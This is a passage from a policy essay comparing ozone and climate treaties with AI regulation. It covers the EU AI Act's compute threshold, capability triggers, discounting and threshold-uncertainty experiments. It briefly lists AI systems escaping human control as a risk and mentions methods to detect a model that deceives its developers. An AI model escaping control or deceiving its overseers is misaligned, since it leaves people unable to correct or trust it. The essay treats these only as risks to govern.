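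The Act therefore needs another way to identify the models. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

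A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers following the code must always assess. These developers must also look for other risks within broad areas such as public health and fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks differently.

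| Risk | Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | always assessed | malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | always assessed | malicious use |
| Manipulation | always assessed | malicious use |
| AI systems escaping human control | always assessed | malfunction |
| Unreliable systems | not singled out | malfunction |
| Effects on jobs | not singled out | systemic risk |
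| Loss of human autonomy | not singled out | systemic risk |

The report uses "systemic risk" to mean broad effects on society, such as changes in the job market, but in European law the term covers help with biological weapons, which the report classifies as malicious use. Negotiators who agreed to limit "systemic risk" without defining it could easily have different dangers in mind.

Naming particular risks also affects where developers put their effort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the code, that the named categories could draw resources away from harms with better recent evidence. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on how much weight to give rare disasters, since a catastrophe that has never happened will always have less evidence behind it than everyday harm.

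### Where these definitions stand legally

The rules on systemic risk took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

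The Code of Practice has less legal force than official technical standards would, because following it does not give developers a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Commission had not yet asked for such standards for general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* has no legal force.

Unlike an ordinary rule on sales, the Act may apply to models that companies never release publicly, as Andrš (2026) warns them in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. That would help regulate models that a developer uses only for its own research.

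### Computing power as the substance list

Regulating computing power has some of the advantages that regulating CFC production had. Only a few developers can afford the largest training runs, and they can estimate the number of operations before they start. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold.

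But the link between computing power and danger changes over time. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, whereas developers keep getting more from the same computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. A dangerous model could then fall well below the threshold.

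Growing budgets push less advanced models above the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

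The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, much as the ozone treaty's members can make an adjustment. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, although an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for developers to contest the presumption.

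Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drawback is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability when better models appear. CFC-11 stayed on the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances regardless of what other chemicals industry invented.

Computing power also differs from CFCs because its risk depends on how it is divided among training runs. Two tonnes of CFC-11 destroy about twice as much ozone as one, so a country's total is a fair measure of its contribution to the damage. Ten models trained with 10²⁴ operations each are not as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁵ if only the larger one can do something harmful. A treaty could set a limit for each training run, but a national quota of operations would be a poor measure of risk.

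### Tested capability as the alternative

Tests of what a model can do measure its danger more directly than a count of training operations does, and the code's chairs suggested exploring thresholds that take capability into account. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can pose different risks if one developer removes material about dangerous viruses from the training data. A capability test could detect this difference even though the operation counts are identical.

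A test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Better prompts or tools may bring out abilities that they missed, so a low score does not prove that a model is safe. A developer that wants to stay under a limit also has little reason to look hard for those abilities because, like New York's garages, it would benefit from a lenient inspection.

AI has no agreed risk scale comparable to ozone-depletion potential. Under the Code of Practice, developers write their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify them to the AI Office. Checking those justifications takes skilled staff. Just before enforcement began, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's chairs had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

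A dangerous capability is also harder to replace than a dangerous chemical. CFCs were good coolants for reasons unrelated to their effect on ozone, so chemists could look for substitutes without that effect. But a model's ability to find flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without weakening useful medical abilities too much, and acknowledges that this takes more effort and innovation than blunter methods.

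A threshold for computing power is probably more useful as a first screen than as a measure of danger. The Stockholm Convention uses its half-life thresholds to decide which chemicals deserve a full review, and accepts other evidence for chemicals the thresholds would miss. The AI Act has a similar structure on paper, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The screen would work much better if regulators also tested smaller models, because they would otherwise find an efficient but dangerous one only by chance or after it had done harm.

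## How environmental agreements define a risk by its timescale

A government that discovers a danger late may still be able to stop it if the harm builds slowly and the response is quick. An agreement must therefore account for four timescales: how long the cause lasts, how long harm takes to appear, how fast the harm then unfolds, and how long a response takes.

| Timescale | Ozone loss | Sea-level rise |
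|---|---|---|
| How long the cause persists | decades to centuries for CFCs | centuries or longer for part of the carbon dioxide |
| How long before harm appears | about 50 years from the first commercial CFCs to the Antarctic hole | decades, with more to come for centuries |
| How fast harm unfolds | gradually, with a sudden loss over Antarctica each spring | gradually |
| How long a response takes | 13 years from the first warning to controls | unfinished more than 30 years after the climate convention |

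### How long the cause lasts

A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time natural processes take to remove about 63 per cent of a single release. If the lifetime is *T* years, the share left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *e* is about 2.718. The table below uses lifetimes and heating figures from *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021) by the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

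| Gas | Lifetime in years | Left after 20 years | Left after 100 years | Share of 500-year heating in the first 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 11.8 | 18% | under 0.1% | 79% |
| CFC-11 | 52 | 68% | 15% | 31% |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 82% | 38% | 17% |
| Carbon dioxide | no single value | | | 8% |

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime in the atmosphere because several processes remove it at very different speeds. Plants and the ocean surface absorb some of it within decades, but the deep ocean and rock weathering take centuries to many thousands of years to remove the rest.

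The effect of cutting a gas's emissions depends on how long the gas stays in the atmosphere. Suppose the world releases a tonne each of methane and CFC-12 every year for 50 years, then halves both. Twenty years later, the air contains about 40 per cent less of this methane but about 5 per cent more of the CFC-12, because even the reduced emissions exceed what the atmosphere removes. Stopping the CFC-12 from accumulating would have required a cut of 61 per cent. Halving CFC production, as the Montreal Protocol first required, could therefore only slow the build-up of the longest-lived chemicals.

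### How long before harm appears

Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs 11 years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Climate change has a longer delay because the ocean absorbs most of the extra heat, 91 per cent of it since the 1970s according to the IPCC. The IPCC expects the deep ocean to keep warming and expanding for centuries to millennia, so sea levels would keep rising even if the amount of greenhouse gas in the air fell.

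A long timescale makes the collective-action problem harder. The people who accept restraint now will not live to see most of the benefit, and the people who will benefit cannot offer them anything in return. A government can also postpone action knowing that its own voters would feel only a small part of the damage.

### Choosing a time horizon

Countries that want to count several greenhouse gases together have to choose a period over which to compare the gases' warming effects. The usual measure is global warming potential, the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over that period compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly, so its global warming potential falls as the period lengthens. The next table converts one million tonnes of methane into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using the latest IPCC values.

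| Source of the methane | Equivalent over 20 years (million tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Equivalent over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Other sources, such as cattle and landfills | 79.7 | 27.0 |

Suppose a government can afford either to stop a leak of one million tonnes of fossil methane or to cut 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On a 20-year horizon it should stop the leak, and on a 100-year horizon it should cut the carbon dioxide. The shorter horizon favours repairing gas pipes, capturing landfill gas and keeping fewer cattle, while the longer one gives more weight to replacing fossil fuels and protecting forests.

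The choice also affects whether natural gas looks better than coal. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a coal plant emits twice as much for the same electricity, gas loses its advantage once the methane that leaks is worth another 2.75 tonnes. That takes a leak of about 33 kilograms for every tonne burned on a 20-year horizon, but 92 kilograms on a 100-year one. (This leaves out the methane that escapes from coal mines.)

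In May 2026, New York State changed the time horizon it uses to compare greenhouse gases from the 20 years set in its 2019 climate law to 100 years. A tonne of methane counts as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 28 over 100. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) estimates that the new accounting lowers the state's calculated emissions for 2023 from 354 to about 191 million tonnes. Only part of the drop comes from the longer horizon, because New York also stopped counting emissions from producing imported fossil fuels in other states.

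Supporters of the change have a reasonable argument that the 100-year figure makes emissions easier to compare because other jurisdictions use it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*. But gas industry speakers at a New York State Bar Association event covered by S&P Global said the longer horizon would benefit them.

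Science alone cannot settle which time horizon to use, because the choice "involves value judgments", according to an overview of an IPCC workshop on these measures. The IPCC does not recommend any one measure. *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons* (Abernethy and Jackson, 2021) proposes deriving the horizon from the temperature limit that countries have adopted. This would make the choice less arbitrary, though countries would still have to judge which limit is right.

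Any fixed horizon also treats a steady source of methane much like a new one. A herd of constant size mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, while a new herd adds to the amount in the atmosphere. According to the IPCC, the 100-year measure overstates the warming effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years.

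A newer measure, GWP*, corrects for this. It multiplies current annual emissions by 0.28 and the change in annual emissions over the past 20 years by 4.24, adds the two, and multiplies the sum by the 100-year value. A herd that has long emitted a million tonnes of methane a year counts as 7.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a new herd of the same size counts as 122 million. This is closer to the physics but raises a question of fairness, since a country with a large old herd gets a much lower figure than a poorer country just building one up.

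### What a future harm is worth today

A 100-year horizon counts the heating in year 99 in full and ignores the heating in year 101. Economists usually let the weight of future harm decline gradually instead, which they call discounting. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *H* that occurs in *t* years counts today as

*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Years until a harm of 100 | Value today at 1% | Value today at 3% |
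|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 86 |
| 50 | 61 | 23 |
| 100 | 37 | 5 |

A policy that costs 40 today and prevents a harm of 100 in 50 years is worth paying for at a discount rate of 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent. One argument for discounting is that money invested now will grow. Another is that future people will probably be richer, so a given sum will matter less to them. Neither argument justifies caring less about people simply because they will live later, and many philosophers reject doing so. The second argument fails if the harm would leave future people poorer than people today.

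Companies tend to use much higher discount rates than governments do. At 15 per cent, the rate in the earlier example of two firms that could pace themselves, a harm of 100 in ten years counts as about 25 today. At that rate, a firm gives a danger ten years away about as little weight as a government discounting at 3 per cent gives one almost 50 years away. Even firms that had solved the collective-action problem among themselves might therefore ignore a slow danger.

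### Slow-onset and extreme events

In the climate talks, "loss and damage" means the harm that climate change does despite efforts to cut emissions and adapt. Negotiators divide its causes by speed into extreme weather events, such as floods and storms, and slow-onset events, such as rising seas and retreating glaciers.

Sudden and slow risks call for different kinds of help. An insurer can cover storms because nobody knows when or where one will hit, so many places can share the risk. It cannot sensibly cover a rise in sea level that is almost certain and will affect every low-lying coast. People there are more likely to need money to move. The UNFCCC summary of a 2023 meeting to design a loss and damage fund also includes a suggestion to assess people's needs and rights before an extreme event, since there would be no time afterwards.

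According to Climate Funds Update (2026), rich countries wanted the fund to fill a few gaps, such as helping displaced people, in a limited number of especially vulnerable countries. Developing countries wanted it to cover all developing countries and everything from rapid response to long-term rebuilding and slow-onset harm. Under the compromise that governments adopted in 2023, the fund covers both extreme and slow-onset events in developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable", but should focus on gaps that other institutions leave. All contributions are voluntary.

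In its start-up phase, the fund has $250 million for projects of $5 million to $20 million each. Climate Analytics (2025) confirms that both kinds of event qualify. The fund does not provide emergency relief, but one of its officials says in Gulf Times' *How UN's loss and damage fund will pay countries* that it hopes to arrange money beforehand so it can pay within perhaps 15 days of a disaster.

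The fund's first response took longer. On 26 August 2026, a flood in Nepal and China killed more than 1,400 people. Nepal asked for help five days later and waited about two months for provisional approval (Awale, 2026, *Not the best climate for climate finance*). The fund set aside $20 million for a recovery that Nepal's government expects to cost $4.7 billion (Arasu, 2026, *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*).

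Slow and sudden harm were closely linked in this case. Arasu reports that decades of warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside together, until the slope collapsed. A rule that treated slow and sudden events separately would have to classify such a disaster as one or the other. The fund's broad mandate avoids that problem, but leaves its board to choose among very different requests with too little money. By the end of June, the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that the board approved none in July and postponed the decision to December.

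Some countries wanted to speed up payments by agreeing on triggers in advance. Under a draft proposal at the November 2026 climate talks, the board would have considered indicators for releasing money after an extreme event. The chairs removed the proposal because countries disagreed too widely, and the European Union objected to "micro-managing" the board, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026).

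### Present and later harms from AI

Researchers and campaigners have had a similar argument over AI. Some stress harms that people already suffer, such as loss of privacy and biased decisions by algorithms. Others stress later and less certain dangers, above all AI that surpasses humans in all areas and escapes their control.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the two sets of concerns are connected, and that people who work on one have good reason to take the other seriously. For example, methods for finding out why a model rejected a loan application may also help to detect a model that deceives its developers. Present harms can also become lasting ones. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of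 technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the trouble. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* accepts that researchers have different priorities but argues that this distinction describes them poorly. The distinction conflates how soon a harm will start, how fast it will unfold and how certain it is. Biased hiring has already started and may continue for decades. An AI-assisted biological attack has not happened, but one could come soon, and its effects could spread within weeks.

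Discounting does little to settle this dispute. A 3 per cent annual discount rate lowers the weight of a catastrophe five years away only from 100 to 86, while people who disagree about whether its probability is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent differ by a factor of a hundred. The dispute is therefore mainly about how likely the catastrophe is and how much policy can do about it. The value of future people matters mostly for harms that are generations away.

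The two sides can still support the same policy for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* recommends this approach, which lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement". For instance, both might back a duty to report AI accidents, one side to compensate victims and the other to get early warning of something worse.

Competition for attention and staff remains despite this kind of agreement. In 2018, when few people worked on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute argued that the two fields took little money or talent from each other and competed mainly for media coverage, which could go almost entirely to current concerns. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent regulation.

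AlgorithmWatch's objection is strongest where there are few regulators, as in the EU's small evaluation unit. An evaluator who spends a month testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons cannot spend that month investigating discrimination. Shared tools reduce this conflict but do not end it, so regulators still have to set priorities.

### Years of negotiation, months of progress

Treaties have usually taken longer than AI now takes to change substantially.

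| Response | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone controls | decision to draft a treaty, 1981 | limits on CFCs, 1987 | 6 years |
| Climate limits | framework convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5 years, and 8 more until it took effect |
| Loss and damage | first raised in the talks, 1991 | first money set aside, 2026 | 35 years |
| New York's climate rules | law passed, 2019 | rules now due at the end of 2028 | 9 years |

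The date for loss and damage comes from Zawya's *COP28 President addresses historic first board meeting*. Most of these delays were political. Countries disagreed about who should pay, and a faster procedure would not have changed that.

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 test of abstract reasoning in May 2025. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to results from the test's organisers that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The change took 18 months, a quarter of the time between the decision to draft an ozone treaty and the first limits on CFCs. The test does not measure danger, but it gives an idea of how much AI models can change while diplomats negotiate a treaty.

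Technical limits can also go out of date during the talks. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, as in the earlier example, a limit that was right when six years of talks began would be 64 times too high when they ended.

Environmental treaties offer a partial solution, because revising an agreement can be much faster than making one. An AI treaty with a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's six-month adjustments could set its first limits early and correct them often. Even six months may be too slow for some dangers, since racing labs in Gan's model complete the takeoff period in 18 months.

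### Rules that start when a capability appears

Negotiators could avoid arguing about dates by tying duties to what a model can do. A rule might require strict security and outside testing once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A government that expects such a model next year and one that expects it in 20 years could both sign, since the second would not expect the requirements to take effect for a long time. In this respect, a capability trigger is another incompletely theorized agreement.

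Timing comes back into the rule because safeguards take time to prepare. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some agreed test, the best scores rise by 20 points a year, and developers need nine months to put safeguards in place. The trigger then has to be at 85 or lower. If regulators test models only every six months, the best score could rise another 10 points between tests, so the trigger should be at 75. In general,

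trigger = danger level − yearly progress × (years between tests + years to respond)

If progress doubled to 40 points a year, the trigger would have to fall to 50. The parties would need to agree on how fast progress could be, instead of when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects slow progress will see a low trigger as a needless burden, much as someone who expects the danger to arrive late will object to an early deadline.

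A trigger commits countries in advance to spend money or accept limits. They may resist that commitment even when its purpose is clear, as they did in the climate talks over rapid payments after disasters. They would also have to agree on the test for when the trigger applies.

Triggers work poorly for slow-onset harms. No single capability marks when AI has damaged the job market or people's ability to think for themselves, and by the time the effect is plain, companies and workers may already depend on the technology. Reviews on fixed dates would suit such harms better because they do not require anyone to notice an emergency first.

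In a race, a trigger applies first to the leader. This could produce the pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leading firm slows down at the safety threshold while its rival catches up. But the firms in that model can expect to stay in business. A developer that believes the race has only one winner would have a strong reason to argue that its newest system falls just short of the trigger, and every month spent disputing the test would extend its lead.

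## Why uncertainty about the danger threshold undermines cooperation

A capability trigger protects people only if it is set below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and nobody knows where that level is. Climate negotiators also face this threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing the danger threshold, the level of an activity beyond which catastrophe follows or becomes likely. The economist Scott Barrett argues that countries can cooperate well without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be, but not without knowing the danger threshold.

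### How a known threshold enforces an agreement

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, first considers countries that all know the threshold and together do just enough to avoid crossing it. If any country does less, it brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else. An agreement to stay on the safe side therefore needs no sanctions because, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" it.

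A game that Barrett later used in experiments shows how this works. Ten players start with €31 each and can each contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, regardless of who contributed it. If the pool falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15. The chips represent cuts in emissions, and the €0.05 payments the gradual harm that any cut prevents.

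Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone gives 15. Each player spends €6, receives €7.50 from the pool and ends with €32.50. A player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €0.75 in payments and, because the group misses the threshold, the €15, ending with €22.75. This makes it a coordination game, in which giving 15 is the best choice if the others do it, but a player has no reason to give if the others give nothing, because one player cannot reach 150 alone.

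Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The group should give 200 chips to remove the risk. But within that range, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 in expected losses avoided plus the €0.05 payment, so nobody has a reason to pay €1 for it. Because the ten players together would gain €2 from it, the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

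| Threshold | Everyone gives an equal share | One player gives nothing and the rest give their share (that player's payoff) | Nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| known to be 150 | €32.50 | €22.75 | €16 |
| anywhere from 100 to 200 | €30 | €37 on average | €16 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a risk-neutral player treats it as €15, and falling one chip short of the threshold still triggers the full loss.

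The theory also gives the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. If everyone is giving enough to be safe, holding back one expensive chip saves a player €0.95 after the lost payment. It also adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range. Cooperation is stable if

width of the range ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

or about 8 chips on either side of 150. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, derive a similar condition for a game in which players either contribute a fixed share of their wealth or give nothing. Contributing pays only if the chance that one's own contribution decides the outcome is greater than *c*/*r*, where *c* is that share and *r* is the chance of losing everything if the group fails. Someone asked for a tenth of their wealth to avert a 90 per cent risk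 should agree if that chance is above 11 per cent. When everyone knows the threshold and the group is exactly on it, the chance is 100 per cent.

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries face a catastrophe unless their emission cuts reach a threshold of 600 units. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for them as a group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, and they can coordinate on avoiding it if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610, the loss that makes avoidance worthwhile rises to 55, while the loss needed for coordination rises to 8,703. Barrett concludes that cooperation can survive an uncertain threshold only in unusual conditions, when the loss is enormous, the range is very narrow and there are few countries.

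### Promising more and giving less

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Germany. They ran four versions of the chip game, each with ten groups of ten. Before giving anything, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's target and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel determined its value at the end.

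| Average per group, in chips | Both known | Only the loss uncertain | Only the threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed target | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Total of pledges | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Actually given | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Games without catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that catastrophe was guaranteed. The remaining four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and catastrophe occurred in all four.

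Players with an uncertain threshold set higher targets than those who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much. About four in five of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of the players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Questionnaire answers from the players with an uncertain threshold suggest that many used proposals to encourage others to give. Only about a third proposed the 200 chips that would have made the group safe, apparently because a lower target seemed more believable.

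When the threshold was uncertain, roughly 30 per cent of players gave nothing, although the theory predicted that all of them would. A slightly larger share gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, so they were willing to do something for the group as long as it cost them only €1.

### A likely loss, and a chance to talk

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes and repeats a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues varied the probability of loss. Six players received €40 each and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120, its members had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the version. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 per cent only half reached it.

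Some of these failures made sense. A player who gives €2 every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and only €4 at 90 per cent. Giving was therefore a bad deal at 10 per cent but an excellent one at 90 per cent, so the failures at 90 per cent are the ones that need explaining. Barrett thinks they happened mainly because the players could not communicate. The students in the chip game could communicate, and they did much better when the threshold was known, though the two games also differ in other ways.

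People will therefore cooperate to avoid a threat only if it is likely enough to justify what they give up, and if they can agree on who does what. Governments can certainly talk to each other, but it is much less clear whether they think an AI catastrophe is likely enough.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the predicted limit of 15.8 chips by varying the threshold's range around 150.

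| Possible thresholds | Width | Result in ten games | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 groups safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 groups safe, 6 with at least a 30% chance of safety | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | catastrophe every time | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | catastrophe every time | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 group with a 7% chance of safety, 9 with none | 18% |

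Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 exactly and probably come from the same games, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. The exact limit depends on the payoffs. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, the same formula gives a limit of 158 chips.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this kind of early warning can restore cooperation. In Australia, 240 participants played a version of Milinski's game in which players lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left if their group failed. They made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups learned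 unexpectedly before the sixth round that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

| Threshold | Average given | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not raise contributions. With the precise warning, contributions in the second half rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but there were only ten groups in each version, so the increase could be due to chance.

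Groups that received the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe by giving $132, or $22 each. Only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The average of $124 is close to the $124.71 that the researchers' model predicts for players who each act in their own interest.

Uncertainty harmed cooperation less here than in the chip game. Repeated rounds may have helped, because players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. The range of possible thresholds also started at zero, so even a small contribution reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the chip game did not.

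A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied this with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, so a group had to contribute half its wealth to reach a threshold of 100 tokens and three-quarters to reach 150. Two sets of groups began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned midway that the threshold was actually around 150.

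| Threshold | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| 150, known from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

Every group that knew the threshold was 100 reached it, but more than a third of those that knew it was 150 did not. Knowing the threshold therefore does not ensure that groups reach it when doing so is expensive. Uncertainty did little harm when the average threshold was only 100, since 80 per cent of those groups still gave that much. The effect was milder than in earlier experiments, perhaps because the range of possible thresholds was narrower.

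Both warnings made people give much more in the second half, but neither reliably helped them reach 150, partly because a group could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 60 by the halfway point, about its fair share under the old range, needed to give 90 of those 100. The warnings did make groups more likely to give at least 100 in total, the amount they had originally expected to need.

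Real-world warnings are less trustworthy than an experimenter's announcement. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that the statistical signs of an approaching tipping point can have other explanations. According to Barrett, such signs also appear only near the threshold, when stopping in time is most expensive.

### What the games leave out

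The stakes were small. Players in the chip game could lose €15, and those in the 750-person experiment could earn a bonus of at most £20. A government at risk of losing a city might be more careful than a student risking a small sum, but it would also face much greater costs and have to answer to voters and companies. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that their tokens don't correspond easily to real climate costs.

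Players were also equal, unlike countries or AI developers. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which three poor players had to give the maximum in the first three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once everyone could choose freely, the rich still gave much less. Letting players make pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich could show that they were willing to make up the difference.

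For AI, the most important thing the game leaves out is a prize for being first. A player who holds back a chip saves money but does not get ahead of anyone. Suppose a player who gave nothing also won a prize, and kept it even if the catastrophe happened. With a known threshold of 150, that player would otherwise lose €9.75 by dropping out, so any larger prize would make dropping out worthwhile. A big enough prize can therefore destroy cooperation even when everyone knows the exact threshold.

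*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, waiting preserves the peace as long as the other side could strike back, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not prevent a catastrophe. If all the competitors knew the danger threshold and stayed below it, the race would be more like the standoff, because each competitor's restraint would keep all of them safe.

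Cooperation may be easier on AI than on climate change in one respect, because few developers can build the most advanced models. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) notes that when avoiding a threshold requires the biggest emitters to act, each has a selfish reason to act if it trusts the others to do the same. This could also be true of the leading AI developers, provided they knew where the threshold was.

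### Red lines without a known location

A red line is a limit that triggers a drastic response from developers or governments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers about red lines for AI that does AI research by itself, which some fear could lead to runaway self-improvement. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems. A precise line, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. One participant worried that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that it may not be clear which capabilities are dangerous until somebody has developed them.

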